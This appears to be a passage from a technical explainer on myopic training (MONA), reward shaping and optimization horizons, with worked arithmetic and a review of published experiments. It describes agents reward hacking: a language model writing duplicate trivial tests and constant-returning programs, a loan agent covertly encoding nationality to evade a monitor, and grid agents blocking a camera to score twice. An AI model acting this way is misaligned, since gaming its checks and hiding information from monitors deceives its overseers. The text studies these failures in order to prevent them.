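The reward horizon is a property of the task and its rewards, while the designer chooses k, the number of steps ahead to optimize in training. In the walking experiment, only the timing of the rewards changed. A designer who sets k to the reward horizon should lose little, but a smaller k may leave out the later rewards that make an action good.

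Sun and colleagues tested different values of k on simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a two-jointed pendulum and making a one-legged robot hop. They trained an expert by ordinary reinforcement learning, recorded its behaviour, and fitted a forecast to the recordings. Since an expert visits only a small part of a large task's states, the forecast was poor in the others. In the tasks with continuous movements, agents with k = 1 learned very little, and agents needed a k of about 20% to 30% of the episode length to perform well. On the pendulum with discrete actions, k = 50 and k = 100 clearly beat ordinary training when episodes were limited to 200 steps. These results, averaged over 25 runs per method, fit the theory that an agent should optimize more steps ahead when the forecast is weak.

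The HuRL experiments separate the effect of the forecast from that of the shorter horizon. When Cheng and colleagues lowered the discount factor early in training but set every forecast to zero, the agent did no better than with the usual discount factor. With forecasts learned from earlier data, it learned faster on all four robot tasks where they tried this, though the gain was minor on one and the final policy may have been worse on another. On a fifth task, where a robot arm had to reach a target and received no partial credit, a handwritten forecast based on the distance to the target led to the best performance much sooner.

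Full-horizon shaping with the same forecasts did worse in these experiments than no shaping. Sun and colleagues had found the opposite. The two groups used different learning algorithms, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that their own was sensitive to how shaping changes the scale of the rewards. Neither result contradicts the invariance theorem.

### Lengthening the horizon again during training

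HuRL starts with a low λ and raises it towards 1 during training. Early on, the agent has little experience and its estimates of distant rewards would be mostly noise, so even a rough forecast is more useful. Later, the agent has enough data to estimate those rewards itself, and the forecast's errors become the larger problem. At λ = 1, those errors no longer affect the objective.

In practice, the best schedule for λ may barely rise. For the hopping robot, tuning produced an almost constant λ of about 0.95, and performance dropped above 0.98. With γ near 1, a λ of 0.95 means looking about twenty steps ahead on average.

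A designer who uses the forecast to prevent hacks should not copy a schedule that ends at λ = 1. Training would begin with the overseer's guidance but end by optimizing the base reward over the full horizon, so any hack that is optimal for that reward would become optimal again. The early training might make the hack harder to discover, but the final objective would not discourage it. Farquhar and colleagues cite HuRL as formally similar to MONA but different in purpose.

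### When looking further ahead earns less

A longer horizon can lower the agent's base return, even though all the bounds above shrink as k grows. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example with no forecast, in which the agent's only choice is between an upper and a lower path on the first step. The agent takes the upper path and earns 91 in total with a one-step horizon, but takes the lower path and earns −91 with a two-step horizon.

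Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one would produce these totals. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and goes up. The two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and goes down. An agent that counted all three rewards would compare 91 with −91 and go up.

This is compatible with the bounds because they limit only the worst case. Having no forecast is the same as forecasting zero everywhere, and with these rewards the largest error is 100. Without discounting, the loss can be at most 400 for k = 1 and 200 for k = 2. The actual losses are 0 and 182, and the one-step agent did better only by luck.

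Luck of this kind can also lead to a hack. If the first step of a long hack happens to earn a high reward within the window, the agent may take it for that reason alone, and later be close enough to the hack's final reward to pursue it. A horizon of k therefore doesn't rule out hacks longer than k steps. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because strategies that look good over the long run but are actually bad should be hard to find by chance. They still treat the horizon as a trade-off, because a longer one usually makes the agent both more capable and more likely to learn multi-step hacks, as it did in their Camera Dropbox experiments.

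Farquhar and colleagues also caution about horizons above one step. Suppose k = 2, so that the reward on step 3 can't directly reinforce the action on step 1. It can still reinforce the action on step 2, which affects the reward on step 2, and that reward does count towards step 1. The reward on step 3 can therefore indirectly change how the action on step 1 is trained. They find the results hard to predict, though probably more benign than those of full-horizon optimization.

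This indirect influence arises when a policy gradient method moves a k-step window along the agent's episodes. An exact planner can avoid it by working backwards from the forecast at the end of each window, using a shorter remaining horizon for each later action in the plan. The Camera Dropbox agents with longer horizons planned this way, so their behaviour is only partial evidence about what a language model would learn from the same k. The problem can't arise when k = 1, because no later action contributes to the reward for the current one.

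## A worked example: one task under five training rules

The task below has only three states, so a reader can work out by hand what an agent learns under each rule. It is constructed for illustration and modeled on *A toy model of the control problem* (Armstrong, 2015), in which a robot should push one block into a hole. A camera watches the hole, and a second program switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block there. The robot receives its reward with probability 0.99 if one block is in the hole and 0.9999 if there are two, so extra blocks slightly raise its expected reward. The robot's best plan is to push one block in front of the camera before pushing others into the hole. It can learn this by trial and error without knowing what the camera does. Farquhar and colleagues based their Camera Dropbox game on this model.

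In the constructed version, the agent is a robot that should deliver one parcel through a hatch. A sensor ends the episode after the first delivery unless the robot has covered the sensor. The base reward is 1 per parcel delivered.

- From *Start*, the agent can deliver, which pays 1 and ends the episode, or cover the sensor, which pays 0 and leads to *Covered*.
- From *Covered*, it can deliver twice, which counts as one action, pays 2 and ends the episode. It can also uncover the sensor, which pays 0 and leads back to Start.

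The discount factor is 0.9, so covering the sensor is worth a one-step delay only if the reward for the double delivery is more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The reward is 2, well above that threshold.

The overseer forecasts the return of an agent that behaves as intended, which is 1 at Start, 0.9 at Covered and 0 at the end. From Start, this agent delivers at once and earns 1. From Covered, it first uncovers the sensor, so the same reward comes one step later and is worth 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues' method for Camera Dropbox gives the same numbers. If the reward for the second parcel were -1 instead of 1, delivering both parcels would earn a total of 0, and the intended policy would be best.

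The table shows what each action earns on its own step.

| Action | Base reward | With the difference in forecasts | With plain addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Cover | 0 | 0 + 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 | 0 + 0.81 = 0.81 |
| Deliver twice | 2 | 2 + 0 − 0.9 = 1.1 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Uncover | 0 | 0 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

In the third column, the two intended actions (delivering from Start and uncovering from Covered) receive a reward of exactly 0. The forecast is the intended policy's value function, so each action's shaped reward is its advantage over the intended action.

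### The whole episode, with and without shaping

Under the base reward alone, delivering immediately earns 1. Covering the sensor and then delivering twice earns 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so a full-horizon agent learns to cover the sensor. This is a multi-step reward hack, because covering the sensor earns nothing by itself but makes the double delivery possible.

Under potential-based shaping, covering has an immediate reward of −0.19, compared with 0 for delivering. The step after covering has a reward of 1.1, so the discounted total is −0.19 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.80. Delivering at once totals 0, so the hack still leads by 0.80, as it did without shaping.

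Suppose the overseer is horrified by the cover and forecasts −100 at Covered. Covering earns 0.9 × (−100) − 1 = −91. The double delivery then earns 2 + 100 = 102, because leaving a state with such a low forecast counts as a large improvement. The discounted total is still −91 + 0.9 × 102 = 0.80.

Covering the sensor becomes worthwhile before the agent has mastered the hack. Suppose that in Covered it delivers twice with probability p, and otherwise uncovers the sensor and delivers one parcel. Covering then has an expected shaped return of −0.19 + 0.99p, which is positive once p exceeds about 0.19. An agent that would deliver twice only one time in five therefore already does slightly better by covering the sensor. Removing the forecast or setting it to −100 at Covered doesn't change that threshold.

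### Plain addition over the whole episode

Without the subtraction, delivering at once earns 1, and covering followed by a double delivery earns 0.81 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.61. But the agent can do better by never delivering anything. Covering and uncovering the sensor once earns 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 and leads back to Start. Each further round trip is worth 0.81 times the one before, so repeating it for ever is worth

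$$\frac{1.62}{1-0.81}\approx 8.5$$

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns that repeated bonuses can have this effect, favouring longer episodes and delayed endings. A time limit would not restore the intended behaviour. With a limit of 20 steps, the highest-scoring plan is to cover and uncover the sensor for 19 steps and deliver twice on the last one, for a total of about 7.6.

Giving the forecasts less weight doesn't make the agent deliver immediately either, as long as the weight is positive. If the designer multiplies all the forecasts by a positive number below about 0.23, the best plan changes from the endless loop to covering once and delivering twice.

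A strong enough objection from the overseer stops the hack. With a forecast of −100 at Covered, covering and delivering twice totals −90 + 1.8 = −88.2, so the agent delivers one parcel from Start. Any forecast below about −0.89 would be enough. Plain addition therefore lets the overseer prevent the hack, unlike full-horizon shaping, but the overseer has to exaggerate. An accurate forecast of what an agent would earn by behaving as intended leads to the loop.

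### One step at a time

With k = 1, the agent in Start compares 0 for delivering with −0.19 for covering, so it delivers. Without the subtraction, it compares 1 with 0.81, and the difference is the same. The later payment of 2 does not affect the choice.

The same agent might also find itself in Covered, through random exploration during training or because someone else left the sensor covered. There it delivers twice, because that earns 1.1 and uncovering the sensor earns 0. The hack takes only one step from this state, so myopic training does not prevent it.

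The example also shows that when the base reward is wrong, an agent can meet the guarantee for forecasts based on an expert's values by hacking. Under this guarantee, the one-step agent must do at least as well as the policy behind the forecast. It earns 2 from Covered, where the intended policy would earn 0.9, and the whole improvement comes from the hack.

Forecasts for states are an awkward way to prevent this. Both kinds of delivery end the episode, where the forecast is 0, so the overseer could make uncovering more attractive than the double delivery only by forecasting more than 2/0.9, or about 2.22, at Start. An agent that behaves as intended earns only 1 from there. An overseer who judges actions can prevent it more easily. If uncovering keeps its approval of 0.9, any approval below −1.1 for the double delivery is enough, because the reward for the double delivery then falls below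 0.9.

### Two steps, or a gradual fade

When the optimization horizon is two steps, the window contains the entire hack. The shaped totals are the same as over the full episode, 0 for delivering and 0.80 for covering, so the agent covers the sensor again. The forecast at Covered cancels out of the total, so lowering it to −100 makes no difference.

With plain addition, the hack also returns when the agent plans two steps ahead, and the loop returns when it plans three. Suppose the agent makes a new three-step plan at every step. In Covered, uncovering the sensor, covering it again and then delivering twice would earn 0.9 + 0.729 + 1.62 = 3.25, against 2 for delivering twice immediately, so the agent uncovers the sensor. In Start, it covers the sensor again, because that plan would earn 2.61 rather than 1. It repeats these two steps and never delivers.

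The gradual method of Cheng and colleagues gives later rewards less weight by lowering the discount factor from γ to λγ. The shaped total for covering and delivering twice is then

$$-0.19+\lambda\times 0.9\times 1.1=-0.19+0.99\lambda$$

Delivering still earns 0, so the agent goes back to the hack once λ exceeds 0.19/0.99, or about 0.19. At that threshold, training uses a discount factor of only about 0.17. The λ of about 0.95 that worked best for the hopping robot would be far above the threshold.

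The expression is the same as the earlier one for an agent that delivers twice with probability p. This is because the forecast describes what the intended policy would earn, so mixing it with the agent's own later rewards is like letting the agent make the next decision with probability λ and otherwise handing the task to the intended policy. The agent covers the sensor if it is likely enough to be the one who benefits.

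Under the gradual method, unlike with a two-step window, a stronger objection from the overseer helps. A forecast of 0 at Covered raises the threshold for λ from 0.19 to 0.56, and a forecast of −100 raises it to 0.99. The hard cut that Farquhar and colleagues prefer helps only if the window is shorter than the hack. Once the hack fits inside the window, the overseer's forecasts for the states along the way have no effect, whereas under the gradual method they have some effect until λ reaches 1.

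### When the overseer likes the cover

So far the overseer has rated Covered slightly below Start. Suppose instead that the overseer believes the cover keeps dust off the sensor, and forecasts 1.2 for Covered. The one-step agent then earns 0.9 × 1.2 − 1 = 0.08 for covering the sensor and 0 for delivering, so it covers the sensor. In Covered, the double delivery earns 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 and uncovering earns 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. The agent delivers twice and completes the hack, even though the reward for the second step never reinforced the first.

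A full-horizon agent trained with shaping covers the sensor with or without the change, since 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.8 is still 0.80.

The one-step agent changes its choice when the forecast at Covered rises above 1.11, which is 0.21 more than the original value. Farquhar and colleagues imitate imperfect overseers by adding normally distributed noise to the forecasts. If the noise at Covered had a standard deviation of 0.1, the forecast would exceed 1.11 with a probability of just under 2%. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the probability would be about 41%.

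An overseer who dislikes the cover can make the same mistake by being too optimistic in general. Adding 1 to the original forecasts makes them 2 at Start and 1.9 at Covered, with the end still at 0. Covering now earns 0.9 × 1.9 − 2 = −0.29, while delivering earns 1 − 2 = −1. The one-step agent therefore covers the sensor, although the overseer still rates Covered as worse than Start.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives the general rule for adding a constant c to the forecast for every unfinished state. The shaped reward falls by c on the step that ends the episode, but by only c(1 − γ) on any other step. Here the loss is 1 for delivering and 0.1 for covering the sensor. Every plan loses c in total discounted reward over a complete episode, so the shift doesn't change which plan a full-horizon agent prefers. A one-step agent counts only the immediate reward, so the shift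 makes covering the sensor more attractive relative to delivering.

Cheng and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the forecast makes no difference, but their tasks never formally end, so the constant also applies to the state the agent stays in after finishing. If the overseer in this example also added 1 to its forecast for that state, the one-step agent would go back to delivering.

If the overseer's forecasts are even more optimistic, the one-step agent never finishes. Adding 1.5 to the original forecasts gives 2.5 at Start and 2.4 at Covered. Without the subtraction, covering the sensor earns 2.16, compared with 1 for delivering, and uncovering it earns 2.25, compared with 2 for delivering twice. The agent therefore keeps covering and uncovering the sensor, much like the one-step agent that kept tidying its tests.

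Better forecasters can also reintroduce the hack. An overseer might leave the forecast to a prediction market, where people bet on how much reward the agent will earn. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders may spot a hack and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the hack is unintended. In this task, a trader who knew what a covered sensor makes possible would forecast 2 at Covered. The overseer would pass on that forecast as approval, and the one-step agent would cover the sensor.

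The table lists the plan that the agent prefers from Start. The forecast at Covered is 0.9 except where the table gives another value.

| Training rule | Preferred plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward, full horizon | Cover, then deliver twice | It earns 1.8, against 1 for delivering |
| Potential-based shaping, full horizon | Cover, then deliver twice | The forecast at Covered cancels, so the lead stays at 0.80 |
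| Plain addition, full horizon | Cover and uncover for ever | The forecasts add up to about 8.5, against 2.61 for the hack |
| One step | Deliver | Covering earns 0.19 less, and the later payment of 2 doesn't count |
| One step, with a forecast of 1.2 at Covered | Cover, then deliver twice | The overseer's forecast puts covering ahead by 0.08 |
| Two steps, with shaping | Cover, then deliver twice | The window includes the payment of 2 |
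| Gradual fade, with λ above about 0.19 | Cover, then deliver twice | Enough of the later payment counts to make up for the 0.19 |

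## Testing what the horizon and the forecast each contribute

The calculations so far describe agents that find the best plan for their objective. In practice, agents explore partly by chance, training stops after a limited time, and overseers make mistakes. Only experiments can show whether the differences between the training rules persist under these conditions. Farquhar and colleagues ran MONA on two tasks with language models and on the Camera Dropbox game. They varied the horizon, the quality of the forecast, the agent's starting behaviour and the source of the forecast, usually one at a time.

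### The same rewards over one step or two

Both language tasks have two steps. In each task, an ordinary agent and a MONA agent received the same reward at every step. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first action.

In the test-writing task, both agents started as Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. They trained on 649 programming problems, and the researchers kept another 500 for evaluation. Each problem came with ten to twenty reference tests that were not used in the reward. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

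For the first 300 to 400 training steps, both agents got better at programming, but a difference may already have been emerging. For a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary agent's tests used only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent's tests included whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was clearly hacking. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent later settled on programs that returned a constant. By the end, it had the higher measured reward, but the MONA agent scored higher on the reference tests.

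The reward strongly encouraged this hack. The grader scored each test separately and averaged the scores, so ten copies of one valid test scored as high as ten different tests. The length penalty was typically between 0.2 and 1.0, but it was only 0.07 for a program of about 34 characters that just returns its input. By choosing tests that such a program could pass, the agent could reduce its length penalty by more than 0.1, the full value of the test grade.

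The loan task had a more precise measure. The agent first summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on that summary. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash checked the summary for references to nationality and deducted up to 1 from the reward. The decision earned 1 if it matched the label in the data and −1 otherwise.

The researchers generated the data so that nationality predicted every label, while comparing income with expenses predicted only 70% of them. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per decision. Over five seeds, the MONA agent roughly reached this limit and the ordinary agent exceeded it. Monitor penalties averaged no more than 0.002 for either agent. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the wording of its summaries without mentioning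 it. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the label the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether this hack needed two steps. They gave the trained agents' summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let it decide. Early in training, the copy did almost as well as the ordinary agent when it read that agent's summaries, so the wording was enough to sway an untrained reader. Later the agent did much better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to write and read its own hints. Myopic training removes the incentive for both versions of the hack, because the reward for the decision arrives one step after the summary.

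The monitor seems to have contributed very little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out of its summaries and still conveyed it covertly. The researchers suspect that the model already avoided the subject before training. If so, nearly every summary earned the same approval, and the MONA agent had almost nothing to learn from on the first step. Its summaries may have stayed neutral because no reward favored anything else. The loan task is therefore a good test of the horizon but hardly tests the forecast.

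Neither task tests potential-based shaping. The researchers added the first-step reward in both arms, so the ordinary agents trained with plain addition over the full episode. With shaping, the grade for the tests would cancel out over the episode. Easy tests would remain the best choice, and false tests would no longer lower the total reward as long as a short program could pass them. In the loan task, shaping would make almost no difference because the monitor hardly ever deducted anything.

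A further experiment showed no effect of the horizon. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each agent knew a private limit for each item. The researchers expected that agents trained on the whole series would learn to take turns winning at very low prices. These agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding hints in their bids, but ended up bidding up to their limits, like agents trained on one auction at a time. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over much longer episodes. A longer horizon creates an incentive for a multi-step hack, but agents do not always find the hack or keep using it during training.

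The positive results also come from tasks built to produce hacking. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues report that they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to make hacking appear with simple training and be easy to see. In the test-writing task, the prompt told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution, because Gemini could already solve such problems well. Without this prompt, the ordinary agent still learned to hack. The MONA agent still did not, but it also learned nothing new, so its gains on the reference tests depend partly on the prompt making it start out worse.

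The small number of runs limits what can be concluded about reliability. Even if each run had a 26% chance of ending in a hack, ten runs in a row would all be clean about 5% of the time. With five runs, the same would be true if the chance of a hack were 45% per run. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the horizon changes what these agents usually learn, but weak evidence that myopic training almost never fails. Because they have only two steps, they also don't test intermediate horizons.

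### Better forecasts, worse forecasts and none

Camera Dropbox allows longer horizons because an episode can last up to 50 steps. The agent moves on a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and loses 0.01 per step. As before, each box in the hole earns 1, and an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's behaviour with *value iteration*, which works backwards from the end of the horizon to find the best action in every state. The result doesn't depend on what the agent happens to explore, so any change in behaviour comes from the objective.

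The experiment varied the horizon from one step to the whole episode and recorded whether the agent failed, pushed one box as intended, or hacked. When the forecast came from the intended policy, the one-step agent did not hack. As the horizon grew, the agent hacked from more starting positions.

The researchers then added normally distributed noise to the forecast. The one-step agent behaved as intended less consistently, and good performance required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave strong performance without hacking. But they could recognize that horizon because they had written down the ideal reward. With only the base reward, a designer would see the return rise as the agent became competent and rise again as it began to hack.

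With the forecast set to zero everywhere, the agent received no approval and needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. However, it avoided hacks better than an agent with a very noisy forecast (noise standard deviation of 0.9).

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the short horizon makes the agent safe and the approval makes it competent. But the agent was safer with no forecast than with a very bad one, so the forecast affects safety too. This is probably because noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box, will make some positions with a blocked camera look attractive by chance. An agent drawn to one of them may be only a few steps from scoring twice. The parcel robot whose overseer liked the cover is a similar case.

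The noise is also less harmful than many real mistakes because it affects each state at random, whereas a human overseer who misunderstands the camera would overrate every position that blocks it. The noiseless forecast came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. Training an agent on that forecast can show that MONA recovers good behaviour, but not that the agent can outperform its overseer.

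The results were similar on larger grids, although both the intended behaviour and the hack needed longer horizons. In another version, the agent had four partly transparent boxes and needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent started hacking. This fits the idea that a horizon is safe while it is shorter than the hack. However, Farquhar and colleagues note that designers won't know in advance how complex a hack is.

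### Where approval enters a longer window

To interpret the runs with longer horizons, a reader needs to know how often the forecast counts. The paper describes this in two ways. Its general formula for longer horizons adds up the base rewards and includes approval once, at the end of the window. With γ = 1, and with a forecast of the next state as approval, this amounts to

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}r_{t+j}+\Phi(s_{t+k})$$

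The appendix on Camera Dropbox instead describes adding the approval to the reward and then running k rounds of value iteration. Approval then counts at every step:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\left[r_{t+j}+\Phi(s_{t+j+1})\right]$$

Heath, who repackaged the released code, also writes the objective with approval at every step but omits the base reward. The two expressions are the same when k = 1, so the ambiguity does not affect the results for MONA itself.

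For k = 2, they can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose the camera is watching, and the agent can either get a box into the hole with one push or waste a step. Pushing now earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and ends the episode. The forecast for the agent's current position is also 0.99, because the intended policy would push on its next step.

| Plan | Approval at the end of the window | Approval at every step |
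|---|---|---|
| Push now | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Waste a step, then push | −0.01 + 0.99 = 0.98 | −0.01 + 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.97 |

If approval counts at every step, the two-step agent wastes a step, faces the same choice again, and keeps stalling, because plain addition causes double counting. But Farquhar and colleagues found more hacking at longer horizons when the forecast was perfect, which fits approval at the end of the window much better. The result would also fit approval based on changes in the forecast, since those changes add up to the final forecast minus the first one. One passage in the paper does describe approval as the overseer's estimate of the "improvement to future prospects" that an action brings.

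The difference affects what the experiment isolates. If approval enters only at the end, a window that covers the whole episode gives the same policies as full-horizon shaping, so the experiment would already contain an exact comparison between shaping and MONA on the same forecast. If a forecast of the next state enters at every step, the longest window gives plain addition instead. Anyone who builds on the results for longer horizons should first check the released code to see which expression produced them.

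### Starting from an agent that already hacks

An agent may avoid a hack because it gains nothing from the hack or because it never discovers it. In the test-writing task, Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both agents tried strategies involving easy tests, but only the ordinary agent adopted them.

They tested this more directly in Camera Dropbox, using a neural network trained with PPO. The agent began with a policy that always hacked, so it did not need to discover the hack. Training with MONA then taught it to push a single box as intended, in about as many steps as training an agent from scratch.

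The paper plots the best of three runs and reports that the other two looked similar. The researchers chose the best run by the reward that counts *both* boxes, so the selection would have favoured a run that kept hacking.

The experiment rules out a lack of exploration as the whole explanation. The agent had both a short horizon and approval based on an error-free forecast, so the experiment does not separate their effects. By the invariance theorem, a fully shaped agent with the same forecast would have no reason to abandon the hack, because its policy would already be optimal.

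The game's starting positions also leave out the difficult case in which the camera is already blocked. The camera looks along the bottom row, and no box ever starts at the edge of the grid. A one-step agent therefore faces a blocked camera only if it has blocked the camera itself. An agent that has learned not to block the camera may still score twice if someone else blocks it, just as the parcel robot delivered twice when it found its sensor covered.

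### Approval based on a frozen model's results

In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues kept the one-step horizon but changed the source of the approval. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen model used the summary to make the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary.

The agent quickly learned to influence the frozen model, although this design seems safe because the agent can't coordinate with its future self. Changing an applicant's nationality changed the decisions again, which showed that the hack had returned even though no later reward reinforced the summary. Approval now depended on what happened after the action, which restored the incentive that myopic training had removed.

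The frozen model's result was almost certainly a more accurate forecast of the base reward than the monitor's rating, which hardly varied. Greater accuracy made the agent less safe because the base reward favoured using nationality.

The experiment compared a very informative signal that rewarded the hack with a signal that contained almost no information. It therefore does not show that every informative forecast is as dangerous as the first signal, or that every forecast made without seeing the results is safe. A fairer comparison would include an overseer who rates in detail how useful each summary is but never sees the decision.

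### What later work has added

Heath's study repeats the Camera Dropbox calculations by value iteration and extends the PPO experiments with learned approval. The figures for the original PPO experiments confirm the published numbers, but they come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, not from a new training run. The table compares them with Heath's best run using learned approval.

| | Ordinary PPO | MONA with exact forecast | MONA with learned approval |
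|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

According to Heath, the ordinary agent optimized the environment's reward over the full horizon. The difference between the first two columns therefore reflects both a shorter horizon and added approval.

The agent in the last column may appear safe and much less capable only because it had hardly begun to learn. It had less than a six-hundredth of the training steps. An agent that does nothing for 50 steps gets a return of −0.5, and this one averaged a true return of −0.363, so it probably spent most episodes wandering until time ran out. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

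The learned overseer was also very simple, consisting of logistic classifiers that combine a few features of the time, state and action into a probability. Heath tried horizons of one and four steps, training sets of 512 and 2,048 examples, and up to 3,072 training steps, mostly with one seed per setting. None of the runs with learned approval returned to heavy hacking. Only much longer runs could show whether these agents would eventually learn the task, the hack or neither.

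### The missing head-to-head test

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to use the same forecast to train agents with potential-based shaping and with one-step approval when the base reward can be hacked. Some earlier studies were similar, but Sun and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues used correct base rewards, and Hu and colleagues measured progress against known solutions.

The two methods address different problems, which may explain the gap. MONA is meant for hacks that the base reward already allows, whereas the following three papers are concerned with hacks of the added reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses potential-based shaping so that the added reward does not create a second mismatch between the measured and the true objective. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that arbitrary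 changes to a reward can lead to hacking, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every shaping component gives the agent something new to exploit.

Camera Dropbox would suit the missing test because its forecast and its ideal reward already exist. Each agent would receive the same forecast, and the shaped agent's potential would have to be zero at the end of every episode, including those that reach the 50-step limit. The researchers would run the test once with the flawed base reward and an accurate forecast, and once with the ideal reward and a poor forecast. The theory gives these predictions for agents that have finished learning.

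| Training rule | Flawed reward, accurate forecast | Ideal reward, poor forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward, full horizon | Hacks | Pushes one box |
| Shaping, full horizon | Hacks | Pushes one box |
| Plain addition, full horizon | Stalls to collect forecasts | Stalls in states that the forecast overrates |
| One step, with or without the subtraction | Pushes one box | Repeats the overseer's mistakes |

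The second column shows what a designer gives up by choosing MONA when the base reward was already correct. The two one-step versions should give the same results, so any lasting difference would suggest a fault in the code or the training method.

With value iteration, these outcomes follow from the mathematics, so the test would only check the implementation. The open question is what neural networks learn in a limited time. A shaped agent may avoid the hack for much of its training and then adopt it, so the researchers would have to measure hacking throughout the run. They should also start some agents from a policy that already hacks, and some episodes with the camera already blocked. To rule out a 5% chance of hacking per run with 95% confidence, they would need 59 runs without hacking. They could also let the overseer choose every action, to see whether training an agent on its forecasts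 achieves anything more.

For language models, the test-writing task needs only one more arm, in which the agent receives the grade for its tests and loses the same amount after writing the program. The researchers could then improve the forecast by having the grader also judge coverage. This should make the MONA agent's tests more thorough, while the fully shaped agent should keep writing easy ones. If the grade were simply added to the reward, the result would depend on its weight. At the original weight of a tenth, even the worst grade would lower the agent's reward by only 0.1, which it could often make up by writing a program 50 characters shorter.

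## Judging where the safety comes from

MONA's agents avoided hacks that ordinary agents learned from the same rewards. The reason could be the overseer's forecast, the short horizon, or the rule that the overseer judges an action without seeing its results. A designer who wants to relax one of these, perhaps to get a more capable agent, needs to know which of them the safety depends on.

### A good forecast over a long horizon

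Over a full episode, potential-based shaping cancels the reward or penalty from every forecast, so even an overseer who recognized every hack and forecast disaster after the hack's first step would give no lasting protection.

Plain addition keeps the forecast in the total reward, so a strong enough objection can stop a hack. But the agent still weighs the objection against all the reward it can earn later. Farquhar and colleagues make this point about *process supervision*, which rewards a model for the quality of its individual steps. They argue that if training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the agent learns a process that both looks good and achieves a high final score, as the ordinary agents did in the two language tasks.

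A reader of the MONA blog post asked whether the method just means giving feedback on the process and not on outcomes. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, replied that it also means not passing rewards backwards in time, and called this a "semi-orthogonal" choice.

### Later rewards inside a one-step formula

A short horizon is harder to recognize than it looks. *Actor-critic* methods, a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms, can score an action by

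$$r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

This is the one-step shaped reward with V in place of Φ. But V comes from the *critic*, a model trained on the rewards the agent collects to predict the agent's return.

In the test-writing example, the agent's programs pass 60% of thorough tests and all easy ones. The critic learns these pass rates, while the overseer forecasts 0.9 after thorough tests and 0 after easy ones.

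| Score for writing the tests | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| With the critic's estimates | 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.2 | 0.1 + 1 − 0.9 = 0.2 |
| With the overseer's forecasts | 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.1 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.7 |

Both rows use a single reward and the same formula, but the first trains the agent to write easy tests. The reward for the program affects the choice of tests through the critic. At the start of training, the critic's estimates may not reflect how easy tests affect the score. Once the agent has earned a few high scores with easy tests, the critic raises its estimate for them, and the next update reinforces writing them.

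Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe this kind of training as reward shaping with the critic as the potential. They write δ for the critic's one-step score and add up the scores with a steeper discount:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{j\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^j\,\delta_{t+j}$$

Setting λ to 0 leaves only the one-step score. With λ = 1, the critic's later estimates cancel, and the result is the actual return minus V(s_t). Cheng and colleagues' gradual fade follows the same algebra but replaces the critic's estimates with a forecast from another source.

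In Schulman and colleagues' advantage estimator, a low λ reduces noise but introduces bias if the critic is wrong. If the critic is exactly right about the current policy, the one-step score equals the full-horizon advantage on average. The update with λ = 0 therefore still optimizes for the return from the whole episode, so this setting doesn't make the agent short-sighted.

Training is myopic only if no later reward can reinforce an earlier action by any route, so counting the rewards in the formula is not enough to show that it is. A learned critic provides one such route. So does an "overseer" model that developers regularly retrain to predict how episodes will score, because after a few rounds it functions as a critic.

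### Six ways to construct approval

If the source of the forecast matters this much, the third candidate needs a closer look. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What the agent might still exploit |
|---|---|
| 1. Predicts how the overseer would finish the task, and whether the action would help | Actions that wrongly seem helpful to the overseer |
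| 2. Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The same, plus mistakes about what the agent will do |
| 3. Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor expects to pay off but doesn't report |
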